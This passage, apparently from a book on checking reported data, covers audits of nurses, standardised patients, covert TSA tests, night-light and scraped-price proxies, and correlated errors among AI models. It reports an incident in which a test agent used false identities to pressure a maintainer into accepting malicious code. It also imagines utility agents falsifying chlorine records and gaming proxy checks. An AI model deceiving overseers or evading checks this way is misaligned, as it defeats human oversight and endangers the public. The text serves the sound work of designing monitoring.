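Banerjee and colleagues found that the official records hid the decline in attendance. Recorded presence fell, but recorded absence did not rise, because more days were recorded as "exempt days" or "machine problems". Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Nurses also reported more surveys and immunisation work in the field, where nobody could check on them. The researchers asked the administration for its list of exempt days, but officials would not share it. Few nurses lost pay in the later months, although the penalties were still officially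 in force.

The visits give only a rough measure of the decline. After the researchers adjusted for the day of the visit, the early difference was 27.9 percentage points with a standard error of 14.8, and the later one was 2.9 with a standard error of 10.5. A moderate effect could have persisted in the second period. But the growth in excuses and the lack of penalties also suggest a decline.

Seva Mandir could enforce the camera scheme because it employed the teachers. It had good evidence about the nurses but no power to act on it. This difference in power may not fully explain why one scheme lasted and the other didn't, because public-service jobs also differ from jobs at a charity.

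When an agent at the utility classes low chlorine readings as probe faults, it is granting itself exempt days. The utility should therefore publish the share of readings that agents have excused alongside the share within limits, and investigate when the excused share grows. Inspectors can also test the probes themselves. If the log has listed a probe as faulty since Monday but two inspectors find on Wednesday that it reads a reference solution correctly, the agent should have to explain the discrepancy.

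### A visitor with a known problem

The nurse scheme had almost no effect on the number of patients treated, even while more nurses came to work. A visitor can confirm that a nurse is at her desk, but not how well she treats patients. To test that, someone has to come to her with a medical problem.

A mystery shopper is a trained person who poses as an ordinary customer. In medicine, an actor called a standardised patient poses as someone with a fixed illness. Doctors write the case and agree in advance on the questions, examinations and treatment that a competent colleague would choose. The actor learns an opening line and an answer to every likely question, visits the clinic, and fills in a checklist soon afterwards. Because every doctor being tested sees the same case, differences in treatment can't come from differences between patients.

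In 2015 Jishnu Das and colleagues published a trial of this method for tuberculosis care in Delhi. They sent 17 actors on 250 visits to 75 private practitioners who had agreed to take part. The practitioners managed the case correctly in 52 visits, or 21%. Many of them had no medical degree, and the researchers had not chosen them at random, so the 21% doesn't describe Delhi as a whole. Practitioners later reported suspecting an actor in about 5% of the visits that the researchers could ask them about.

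The researchers also tested 69 of the practitioners openly on a similar case, and 73% ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test. Only 10% had done so when an actor came to the clinic with the same complaint. Most of them evidently knew what to do but didn't do it, which an examination could not have revealed.

A 2016 study by the same economist and others found a similar gap between workplaces. Some doctors in rural Madhya Pradesh worked in a public clinic and also ran a private practice. When standardised patients visited the same doctors in both places, the doctors did better in their private practice on every measure of quality.

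The example utility could test the agents that answer its phones with staged calls. The caller says her water has smelled of solvent since the morning and her neighbour has noticed it too. The right response, written down beforehand, is to tell her not to drink the water, open an emergency ticket and send a technician within two hours. By the detection formula for random sampling, if 59 such calls in a row get the right response, the utility can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of calls like these go wrong.

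The test calls need different voices, addresses and wording, or the agents may learn to recognise them. The households at those addresses have to know about the test, and a person has to be ready to stop the response before a technician leaves a real emergency to attend a test call.

### Fake weapons at airport checkpoints

A mystery shopper can also pose as an attacker. In 2015 ABC News reported that in 67 of 70 attempts, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried fake explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints overseen by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

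If those 70 attempts were like a random sample of similar ones, the screeners' true detection rate was probably between 1% and 12%. Seventy tests are enough to establish a failure this large. The results are classified, so outsiders can't check how the testers chose their methods. In testimony titled *TSA*, the department's inspector general, John Roth (2015), told Congress that his office had found consistent results at eight airports of different sizes. He said the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, so a skilled smuggler might have done at least as well.

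The auditors tested the whole checkpoint and found faults in the machines, the procedures and the screeners' work. An inspection of the machines alone would have missed the last two. Covert tests can also show whether spending has helped. Roth's office tested checked-baggage screening in 2014 and found no improvement on its 2009 results, although the TSA had spent more than $550 million in between.

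Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* reports that screeners at forty airports did worse when outside contractors ran the tests than when local TSA staff ran them. Officials at seven of ten airports admitted that they had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the test coordinator sometimes stood at the checkpoint during the test, which was another giveaway.

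Even when tests are good, someone still has to fix the problems they find. Defense Daily quotes the office's finding that, since 2015, TSA inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities from covert tests to a new process for resolving them. By September 2018, the process had formally resolved none of them.

### When the observer depends on AI

Surveys are a cheaper way to collect people's observations. The utility could ask 2,000 customers online whether their water tasted odd last week, but it would need to know that the answers came from 2,000 real customers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that gives answers consistent with an invented person's age, income and education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions that survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. It could also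 skew a poll's results when instructed to.

That shows what is possible, but not how often it happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, while chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, which suggests the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

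Prolific, which sells access to survey respondents, made the tool and paid for the study. In trials, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2.4%, which could account for all the flagged responses at the 12 companies. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), who include a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company, argue that he overstates the threat.

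A real person can also hand in an AI system's answer. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI for open-ended questions. Similarly, if an inspector dictates a few words and lets a model write the paragraph, the model may add a plausible detail that nobody saw. Inspectors should therefore write their own notes, on paper or on a device without a writing assistant.

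Photographs have lost some of their value for the same reason. In Udaipur, a dated picture of a teacher with her class was strong evidence that she had come to work. In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in north-west England, a picture on social media appeared to show serious damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. The bridge was undamaged, but Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains over it for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, and 32 services ran late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) notes that nobody has verified where the picture came from, though people suspect it was made with AI.

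Network Rail treated the picture as an unverified report. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the transport minister explains that response teams slow or stop trains and send staff to look, while others check drivers' reports, cameras and structural sensors. This was sensible, but it means that anyone with a convincing picture can delay trains for an hour. A false picture of an intact bridge would be more dangerous, because it could persuade someone to cancel the inspection.

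Software can also pressure the observer. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed what some agents had done during a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to place malicious code in a real public software project. The change needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes such a project accepts. The agent created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

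AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. The institute does not know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed the situation was real. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, thinks that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the human decisions involved: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The maintainer was still dealing with one agent that looked like several people. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding, and it did so narrowly.

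An inspector at the utility could get messages from apparent colleagues asking her to postpone a visit or accept an explanation. She should treat strangers who agree with one another online, however many there are, as a single unconfirmed source. She should act on a request to change a visit only if it comes face to face or through a phone number she already had, and only if her partner agrees.

### What a visitor cannot see

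A visit at a random time finds a problem only if the problem, or some trace of it, is there at that moment. The detection formula gives the chance that at least one visit to a treatment works coincides with it, with f now the share of the year that the problem lasts:

| How long the problem lasts | 12 visits a year | 50 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| All year | 100% | 100% |
| One month | 65% | 99% |
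| One week | 21% | 62% |
| One day | 3% | 13% |
| Forty minutes | 0.1% | 0.4% |

If a technician had permanently moved the probe, inspectors who check its position would find out on their first visit. Continuous instruments are better for detecting short events, such as the forty minutes of low chlorine at 03:10. Inspectors would almost certainly miss that, and would have no chance of catching it if they visited only during office hours.

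Some harms are present all the time but too slow or too faint to notice. Water with dangerous amounts of lead in it can look and taste normal, so a visitor to a kitchen in Flint would have had to take a sample and have a laboratory test it. A pipe that loses a tenth of a millimetre of metal a year looks the same from one month to the next. Inspectors can detect slow change by measuring the same marked spot each year and keeping the old results, as long as someone still knows how to take the measurement.

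Software is even harder to check, because a controller looks the same whatever program it runs. An inspector in the control room sees only what the software displays. She could connect a device to read the program from the controller and compare its fingerprint with that of the approved version, but the copy the controller returns may not be accurate. At Natanz, Stuxnet hid its code from engineers who used the standard tools to read the controllers.

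## Night lights, scraped prices and other proxies for official figures

Inspectors can't visit a whole economy to see how fast it is growing, as they can visit a treatment works. Economists who doubt an official figure for growth or inflation instead compare it with a proxy indicator, a quantity that moves with growth or inflation and that other people collect in another way.

### How a proxy tests a report

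The example utility could use its monthly electricity bill as a proxy to check its agents' reports of how much water they deliver. Pumping takes electricity, and the grid company bases the bill on readings it takes from its own meter.

1. An analyst fits the relation in a period she trusts. For the 36 months before the agents took over, staff read the flow meters themselves. She draws the straight line that best predicts each month's water from its electricity. In an average month, 500,000 kilowatt-hours went with 1,000,000 cubic metres of water, and the line typically missed by 20,000.
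2. She uses the line to predict this month's water. The bill shows 500,000 kilowatt-hours, so she expects 1,000,000 cubic metres.
3. She compares the report with the prediction. The agents report 1,080,000 cubic metres, a gap of 80,000.

The standard error of such a prediction is:

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here, s is the typical miss, n is the number of months used to fit the line, x is this month's electricity, x₁ to xₙ are the electricity figures for those earlier months, and x̄ is their average. In a month with average electricity use, the last term is zero and the standard error is about 20,300 cubic metres, so the gap is nearly 4 standard errors. The agents may have exaggerated, but new pumps that use less electricity would also produce a gap.

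An exaggeration of 2% is only one standard error in a single month. As with the water balance, it is easier to detect over a longer period. Over a year of fairly average months, the standard error of the average gap falls to about 6,700 cubic metres, so 2% is 3 standard errors. But if staff had already exaggerated by 2% during the first 36 months, the line would include their exaggeration and the analyst would see no gap.

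### Light seen from space

Since the 1970s, US Air Force satellites have carried sensors that detect clouds by moonlight and also pick up the lights of towns. Each satellite passes over every place once a night, between 8:30 and 10 pm local time. Government scientists discard observations affected by bright moonlight, cloud, late sunsets in summer, the northern and southern lights or forest fires. They average the rest, about 39 nights a year for each place, into a grid of squares less than a kilometre across. Each square gets a whole number for brightness, from 0 (dark) to 63.

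Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, compared these numbers with the official gross domestic product (GDP) of 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. Within a country, 10% more light went with about 3% more GDP, an elasticity of roughly 0.3. For long-run growth in 113 low- and middle-income countries, they found:

growth in GDP = 0.365 + 0.327 × growth in light

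Both growth figures are changes in logarithms over 13 years. Light seems to grow about as fast as true output, with an estimated elasticity of 1.15. The multiplier in the formula is much smaller because light also changes for other reasons. A new steelworks, for example, adds more light than a software company of the same value.

The 0.365 comes from the countries' official figures. It means the formula predicts growth of about 2.8% a year for a country whose light did not change. If all 113 governments had exaggerated by the same amount, the formula, like the analyst's line at the utility, would have included the exaggeration.

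### Weighting lights against national accounts

A prediction from lights can be less accurate than the official figure it is supposed to check. Henderson and colleagues therefore combine the two, with more weight on whichever has the smaller error. If V₁ is the variance of the error in official growth and V₂ is the variance of the error in the prediction from lights, the best weight for the official figure is:

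V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)

Their estimates put V₂ at about 0.035. V₁ is about 0.037 for the 30 countries whose statistics the World Bank rated worst, so the official figure gets a weight of 0.48 and the lights get 0.52. For the other 83 countries V₁ is only 0.006, and the official figure gets 0.85.

Myanmar reported growth of 10% a year, but its night lights predicted 3.3%, and the weighted estimate is 6.5%. Burundi reported that its economy shrank by 0.7% a year, but its night lights predicted growth of 2.9%, and the weighted estimate is 1.1%.

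If a country's accounts were as good as those of the 83 better-rated countries, these variances imply that the difference between its reported and predicted growth over the 13 years would have a standard error of √(0.035 + 0.006), or 0.20. Myanmar's gap is 0.82, about 4 standard errors. Burundi's is 2.3 standard errors, but among 30 countries, chance would produce at least one gap that large nearly half the time. Burundi's predicted growth is also almost the same as it would be if its light had not changed, so it mostly reflects average growth elsewhere.

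The weights depend on two assumptions that the data can't confirm. One is that errors in the lights data are unrelated to errors in the national accounts. The other is that 90% of the variation in reported growth among the better-rated countries is real. If the share were 80%, the worst-rated countries' official figures would get a weight of 0.41, and if it were 100%, 0.56.

### Do autocracies exaggerate growth?

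Henderson and colleagues suspected that Myanmar's rulers had exaggerated economic growth. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) tested whether autocracies in general report more growth than democracies for the same growth in night light. He allowed the elasticity of reported GDP with respect to light to vary with a country's political freedom, after accounting for fixed differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

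The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported early results in which 10% more light at night was associated with 2.4% more GDP in the most democratic countries and 2.9% to 3.4% more in the most authoritarian. The final estimate, based on 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* gives the example of an autocracy with true growth of 2%, which would report 2.7%.

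Autocracies' economies might simply produce more output for each unit of light. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an earlier version of the study, considers this possibility at length and finds that differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity and statistical capacity did not explain the result. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in the year before an election. Among poor countries that initially qualified for a form of international aid, the gap appeared only after they had become too rich to receive the aid and no longer gained money by reporting low GDP.

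Martinez also found that the gap appeared only in investment and government spending, parts of GDP for which statisticians rely on the government's own records. It did not appear in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which household surveys can check.

This pattern fits exaggeration, but wasteful building could contribute to it too. A government that builds an airport nobody uses has still spent the money, so the airport counts towards GDP even if it stays dark at night. The size of the overstatement is also uncertain. The earlier version, which used data from 179 countries up to 2008, put it at 15% to 30%. Both estimates are averages, so they can't show how much any one government exaggerated.

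### Supermarket prices in Argentina

A proxy for inflation can be much closer to what it checks, because it can use actual prices from shops' websites. The economist Alberto Cavallo began collecting these prices when Argentina's official inflation figures stopped matching what people saw in shops. According to his slides, *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), the government had tried to identify the shops that official price collectors visited, and it intervened in the national statistics office in 2007.

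His method, web scraping, uses software to visit a shop's website every day. The code behind each page labels the product, the brand and the price, so the software can copy them into a table and track the price of the same product, such as a tin of condensed milk, for years. The researcher then weights the price changes by how much households spend on each kind of product. If bread and milk were the only products, with weights of 60% and 40%, a 2% rise in bread and a 1% rise in milk would make inflation 1.6%.

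Cavallo kept the rest of the calculation as close as possible to the official one. According to Inflación Verdadera, the website where he published his Argentine indexes, he combined daily prices from two large Buenos Aires supermarkets with the methods the statistics office used before 2007. A difference in formula was therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between his figures and the official ones.

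In *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) measured inflation in five Latin American countries using online prices from the largest supermarket in each, collected between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, online inflation was close to the official rate. In Argentina it was nearly three times as high. The averages on his slides give a somewhat smaller ratio, with 20.1% a year online and 8.5% officially. At those rates, goods that cost 100 pesos would cost 173 pesos three years later by the online index and 128 by the official one.

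Supermarkets don't sell housing, bus rides or school places, so their prices can rise faster or more slowly than the cost of living. But that was also true in the other four countries, where the supermarket and official inflation rates agreed. For this to explain Argentina's gap of more than 11 percentage points a year, its supermarket prices would have to differ unusually from prices in the rest of its economy.

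The check was also cheap enough for outsiders to repeat. In *Measuring inflation in Argentina*, Ramírez Muñoz de Toro, Uriarte and colleagues (2019) describe an Argentine university project that used scraped data to estimate price indexes for individual cities. They estimated that it cost a thousandth as much as traditional collection.

### Electricity, rail freight and bank loans in China

China's growth is harder to check, because no website lists it. When Li Keqiang, who later became premier, was party secretary of Liaoning province, he told the American ambassador that he distrusted the official data. According to the Lowy Institute's *Li Keqiang index dead long live new Li Keqiang index*, he looked at electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans instead. The Economist turned these into an index after WikiLeaks published the conversation.

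CSIS's *Measurement Muddle* gives the index's usual weights as 40% for electricity, 35% for loans and 25% for freight. The choice of weights matters when the three grow at different rates. If electricity grows by 1%, loans grow by 14% and freight falls by 10%, the index grows by 2.8% with the usual weights. With 60% on loans, 30% on electricity and 10% on freight, it grows by 7.7%.

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, chose the weights by comparing the three measures with night lights in China's provinces between 2004 and 2013. This gave loans well over half the weight and freight much less than a third. In late 2015, when many analysts thought growth had collapsed, freight and electricity were weak but lending was still growing fast. The reweighted index put growth slightly above the official rate.

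That result can't rule out long-running exaggeration in the official figures, because Clark and colleagues converted their index into a growth rate by scaling it to match official GDP growth up to 2012. In *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?*, US Federal Reserve researchers Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2025) combined many indicators, including retail sales and other countries' reported exports to China, but similarly took the long-run trend from official GDP. They concluded that official figures had not recently overstated growth.

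In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) relied less on the official total by re-estimating companies' output from value-added tax data and using local indicators that officials were less likely to manipulate. The provinces' reported GDP added up to more than the national figure, so the national statistics office had to correct the provincial figures downwards. According to NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*, these corrections were roughly right until 2008 and too small afterwards.

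Estimates for 2025 differ even more. Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) reports the Bank of Finland's estimate alongside a lower one from Rhodium Group, a research firm. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) differs most from the official figures on investment.

| Source | Period | Official growth | Alternative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
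| Clark and colleagues | Late 2015 | 6.8% | Slightly higher |
| Chen and colleagues | 2008–2016 | Varied | 1.7 points a year lower |
| Barcelona and colleagues | Late 2024 | About 5% | About 5% |
| Bank of Finland | 2025 | 5.0% | About 4% |
| Rhodium Group | 2025 | 5.0% | 2.5% to 3.0% |

The studies cover different years, so they don't all contradict one another. The sharpest disagreement, over 2025, remains unresolved. The studies agree more closely that official growth was too smooth in the 2010s. Barcelona and colleagues found that it varied less than growth in almost any other country. Their indicator fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while the official rate hardly moved. Since the pandemic, the official rate has varied about as much as other countries' rates.

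The utility's auditor could look for the same sign. Suppose independent chlorine readings at one works have a standard deviation of 0.05 milligrams per litre. If 100 readings in the agents' database have a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. An agent may have replaced the extreme readings with typical ones, which can leave the average unchanged.

### Saturation, new sensors and a changing economy

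The brightness scale stops at 63, so a city centre already at 63 can't get any brighter in the data. This affects only about 0.1% of squares worldwide and almost none in poor countries, but 1.6% in the Netherlands. Changes to the sensors can be harder to handle. The Air Force adjusted their sensitivity without recording the setting, and each satellite aged before another replaced it. Economists can remove a change that affects every country equally by comparing countries within the same year, but not when they study a single country.

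Gibson, in *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer*, adds that the old images are blurred and that their production ended in 2013. Data from a newer satellite sensor, VIIRS, had 80% more power to predict GDP across almost 300 European regions. The two series must be joined carefully because a change of sensor can look like a change in the economy. Regan (2025) adjusts for saturation, blurring and the change of satellites to produce a comparable series from 1992 to 2023. In several low-income settings, this series predicts local development better than the unadjusted data, especially over time.

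Even a perfect sensor can mislead if the relation between the proxy and the economy changes. Bank loans, rail freight and electricity tracked an economy built on heavy industry better than they track one in which services produce more than half of output. Oil fields also distort night-light readings because they burn off unwanted gas. In sub-Saharan Africa, places with these flares had 1.5% of the population but produced 31% of the light. Lights also respond weakly to recessions. Indonesia's GDP fell by 13% between 1997 and 1998, but its light fell by only 6%, perhaps because people keep their lamps when they lose income.

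An analyst can look for such changes by refitting the relation every year in places whose official figures she trusts. If it has shifted there too, she should not blame the shift on the government she is checking. This requires good official figures somewhere, so cuts to statistical agencies weaken proxies as well. A second proxy also helps, though less if the same event can distort both.

People can also manipulate a proxy once they know that others rely on it. "As soon as an index becomes popular, it gets manipulated," an economist told CSIS about the Li Keqiang index. Analysts therefore look for figures that are hard to falsify, such as trade that another country also records, or that seem too dull for anyone to bother manipulating. Some have suggested sales of underwear or pickled vegetables. At the utility, agents that learned about the electricity check could pump water in a circle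 to raise the electricity bill, though this would cost money and wear out the pumps.

### What AI changes

Anyone with the satellite files can add up the light from a country and get the same answer. An AI model that looks at daytime pictures of roofs, roads and parked lorries might estimate output more accurately, but nobody could check its reasoning by hand. If its developers trained it on the suspect country's official figures, it could learn to reproduce the exaggeration. They should train it on countries with reliable statistics, holding some back to measure its error. They should also keep using the same version, because an update could change the estimate even if nothing on the ground had changed.

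The images also need to be protected, because a model that sharpens them or fills in areas under cloud adds details that no sensor recorded. The scientists who processed the night lights discarded cloudy observations instead of filling them in, which left gaps in the data. People can check a model's counts of lorries or new roofs by counting them in a random sample of the original images.

Software that sets prices also affects how well scraped data reflects what customers pay. Neudata's *Gauging inflation dynamics using online pricing data* summarises research by Cavallo on the influence of large online retailers, which found that prices were changing more often and becoming more uniform across places. This makes one website a better guide to prices across a whole country, but it also makes the time of collection matter more. A scraper that always runs at 3 am could miss a price that customers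 pay at noon.

A pricing algorithm could also detect the scraper and show it a price that no customer gets, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. To check for this, a statistics office could send people to buy a random selection of products and compare the receipts with the scraped prices. It should also save each web page as the scraper received it. If a language model extracts the prices and fills in a missing one with a plausible guess, the saved page will show that the shop listed no price.

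Generative AI also makes it easy to create fake shops. Suppose prices at 50 real shops rise by 20%, and someone adds 50 fake shops whose prices rise by 8%. A scraper that weights every shop equally would report a 14% rise. A fake shop has no customers, so it can list milk at a false low price without having to sell it at that price or turn people away, as a real shop would.

Cavallo and Rigobon's *Billion Prices Project* focuses on large retailers that sell both online and in physical shops, because most purchases still take place at such retailers. This rule would also help with checking AI-run processes, because someone can visit the shops and confirm that a product such as milk is on the shelf.

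## Shared causes of failure and the value of unlike indicators

In a common-mode failure, several checks fail at once from a shared cause. For example, two chlorine probes can both read too high if a technician calibrated them with the same bad solution. Similarly, rail freight and electricity use can both understate a country's growth when services replace heavy industry. The more often such failures happen, the less each extra check is worth, and a manager won't notice this if she only counts her checks.

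### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task. A computer runs all the versions and uses the answer most of them give. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any given two will fail together on one input in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their output with that of a trusted reference program.

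The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, these rates imply that two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. Programs from both universities often failed on the same input.

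Some students made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. But programs with different mistakes could also fail together because the same unusual input exposed those mistakes, sometimes in parts of the code that seemed unrelated.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming. They argued that stricter development and more testing would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, they had removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

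Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, and that their critics had published no failure rates for that experiment. A NASA study of 20 programs had also found that failures were not independent. The study used a development method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group that ran the analysis. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in their 2005 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

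Voting still improved reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on only about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of about forty.

### Why separate work fails together

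In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an explanation of why programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers share nothing. Some inputs are harder than others, and every programmer is more likely to fail on the hard ones. When a questionnaire asked Knight and Leveson's students which parts of the problem had caused them the most trouble, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

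The same reasoning applies to checks on the example utility. Suppose 80% of faults are easy to find, and each check misses 5% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each check misses 30% of those. Each check then misses 10% of all faults. If two checks were independent, both would miss 1%, but here the figure is:

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.02, or 2%

If θ is the chance that a check misses a particular fault, the chance that two such checks both miss a random fault is the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find, so two checks of the same kind nearly always miss the same fault more often than they would if their misses were independent.

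Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Faults that are hard for one method may be easy for another. Suppose the second check misses only 5% of the faults that the first finds hard, but 11.25% of the rest. It still misses 10% overall, yet both checks now miss only:

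0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1125 + 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0075, or 0.75%

Two unlike checks can miss the same fault less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, shows that this is possible in theory for physical equipment. The chance that both checks fail is the product of their average failure probabilities plus a third term. For two checks of the same kind, that term is a variance, which can't be negative. For unlike checks it is a covariance, which is negative when one check tends to be strong where the other is weak. For example, a meter that records every minute will catch a forty-minute loss of chlorine but may miss its own slow drift. A technician with a freshly prepared reference solution will catch the drift but almost certainly miss the forty-minute loss. A second meter of the same model would probably miss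 the drift too.

### Counting what several checks are worth

The effective number of indicators is the number of fully independent indicators that would carry as much information as a given correlated set. If n indicators are equally reliable and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, it is:

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Ten indicators with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent indicators (10/5.5), the same as two indicators with a correlation of 0.1 (2/1.1). At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand indicators count as slightly less than two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

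The relevant correlation is between the probes' errors, not their readings. Two good probes rise and fall together because the chlorine level does, which doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. Measuring their errors requires comparing both with a trustworthy reference, and even that covers only ordinary errors, not deliberate falsification. Ten probes may drift independently for years, but if they all send their readings through one network, an agent that controls the network can falsify all ten at once.

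The beta-factor model deals with shared causes more directly. Engineers developed it for backup equipment in dangerous plants. The beta factor, β, is the share of a check's misses that come from a cause affecting every check. If each check misses a fraction p of faults, the chance that all n checks miss a fault is:

βp + (1 − βp) × qⁿ

Here q = (1 − β)p / (1 − βp) is the chance that a check misses a fault when the shared cause is absent. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of faults would together miss 0.1%. If a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause (β = 0.2), the three together miss about 2%, or twenty times as many.

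Adding a fourth check barely lowers the miss rate, because the shared cause alone accounts for the 2%. Halving β to 0.1 lowers the rate to about 1.1%. If the shared cause is the network that carries all the readings, the utility would gain much more by moving one meter off that network than by connecting another meter to it.

### Correlated errors in AI models

An AI system can now write dozens of versions of a program in the time a student needs to write one. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI models in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models and had each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115.

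Changing the programming language or the company's model did not eliminate shared failures. Of 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs had failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical error. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they drew the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. In other cases, the specification was ambiguous, and a program could follow a reasonable reading of it and still get the wrong answer.

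Voting helped here too. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three on 131. But much of this difference comes from one program with 10,469 failures, without which the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing an error that only one program makes, but cannot help when most of them make it.

Studies of question-answering find the same pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. In results from 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. In results from 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when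 they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that errors may not become more independent as models improve.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answer. This correction helps researchers measure how similar two models are, but it matters less to a utility that relies on both, because the utility gets the wrong answer either way.

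*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) directly measures how many independent judges a panel of models is equivalent to. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Using models from different companies made little difference, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies.

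Agreement among the models was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. The panel as a whole was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

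Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of questions. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever a majority of people chose. People also disagree about many of the sentences, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable. But the panel of models was worth only 2.0 judges on a separate test with fixed correct answers. None of these studies involved checking a water company's records, and they measured honest mistakes rather than attempts by models to hide something.

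### An auditor from the same model family

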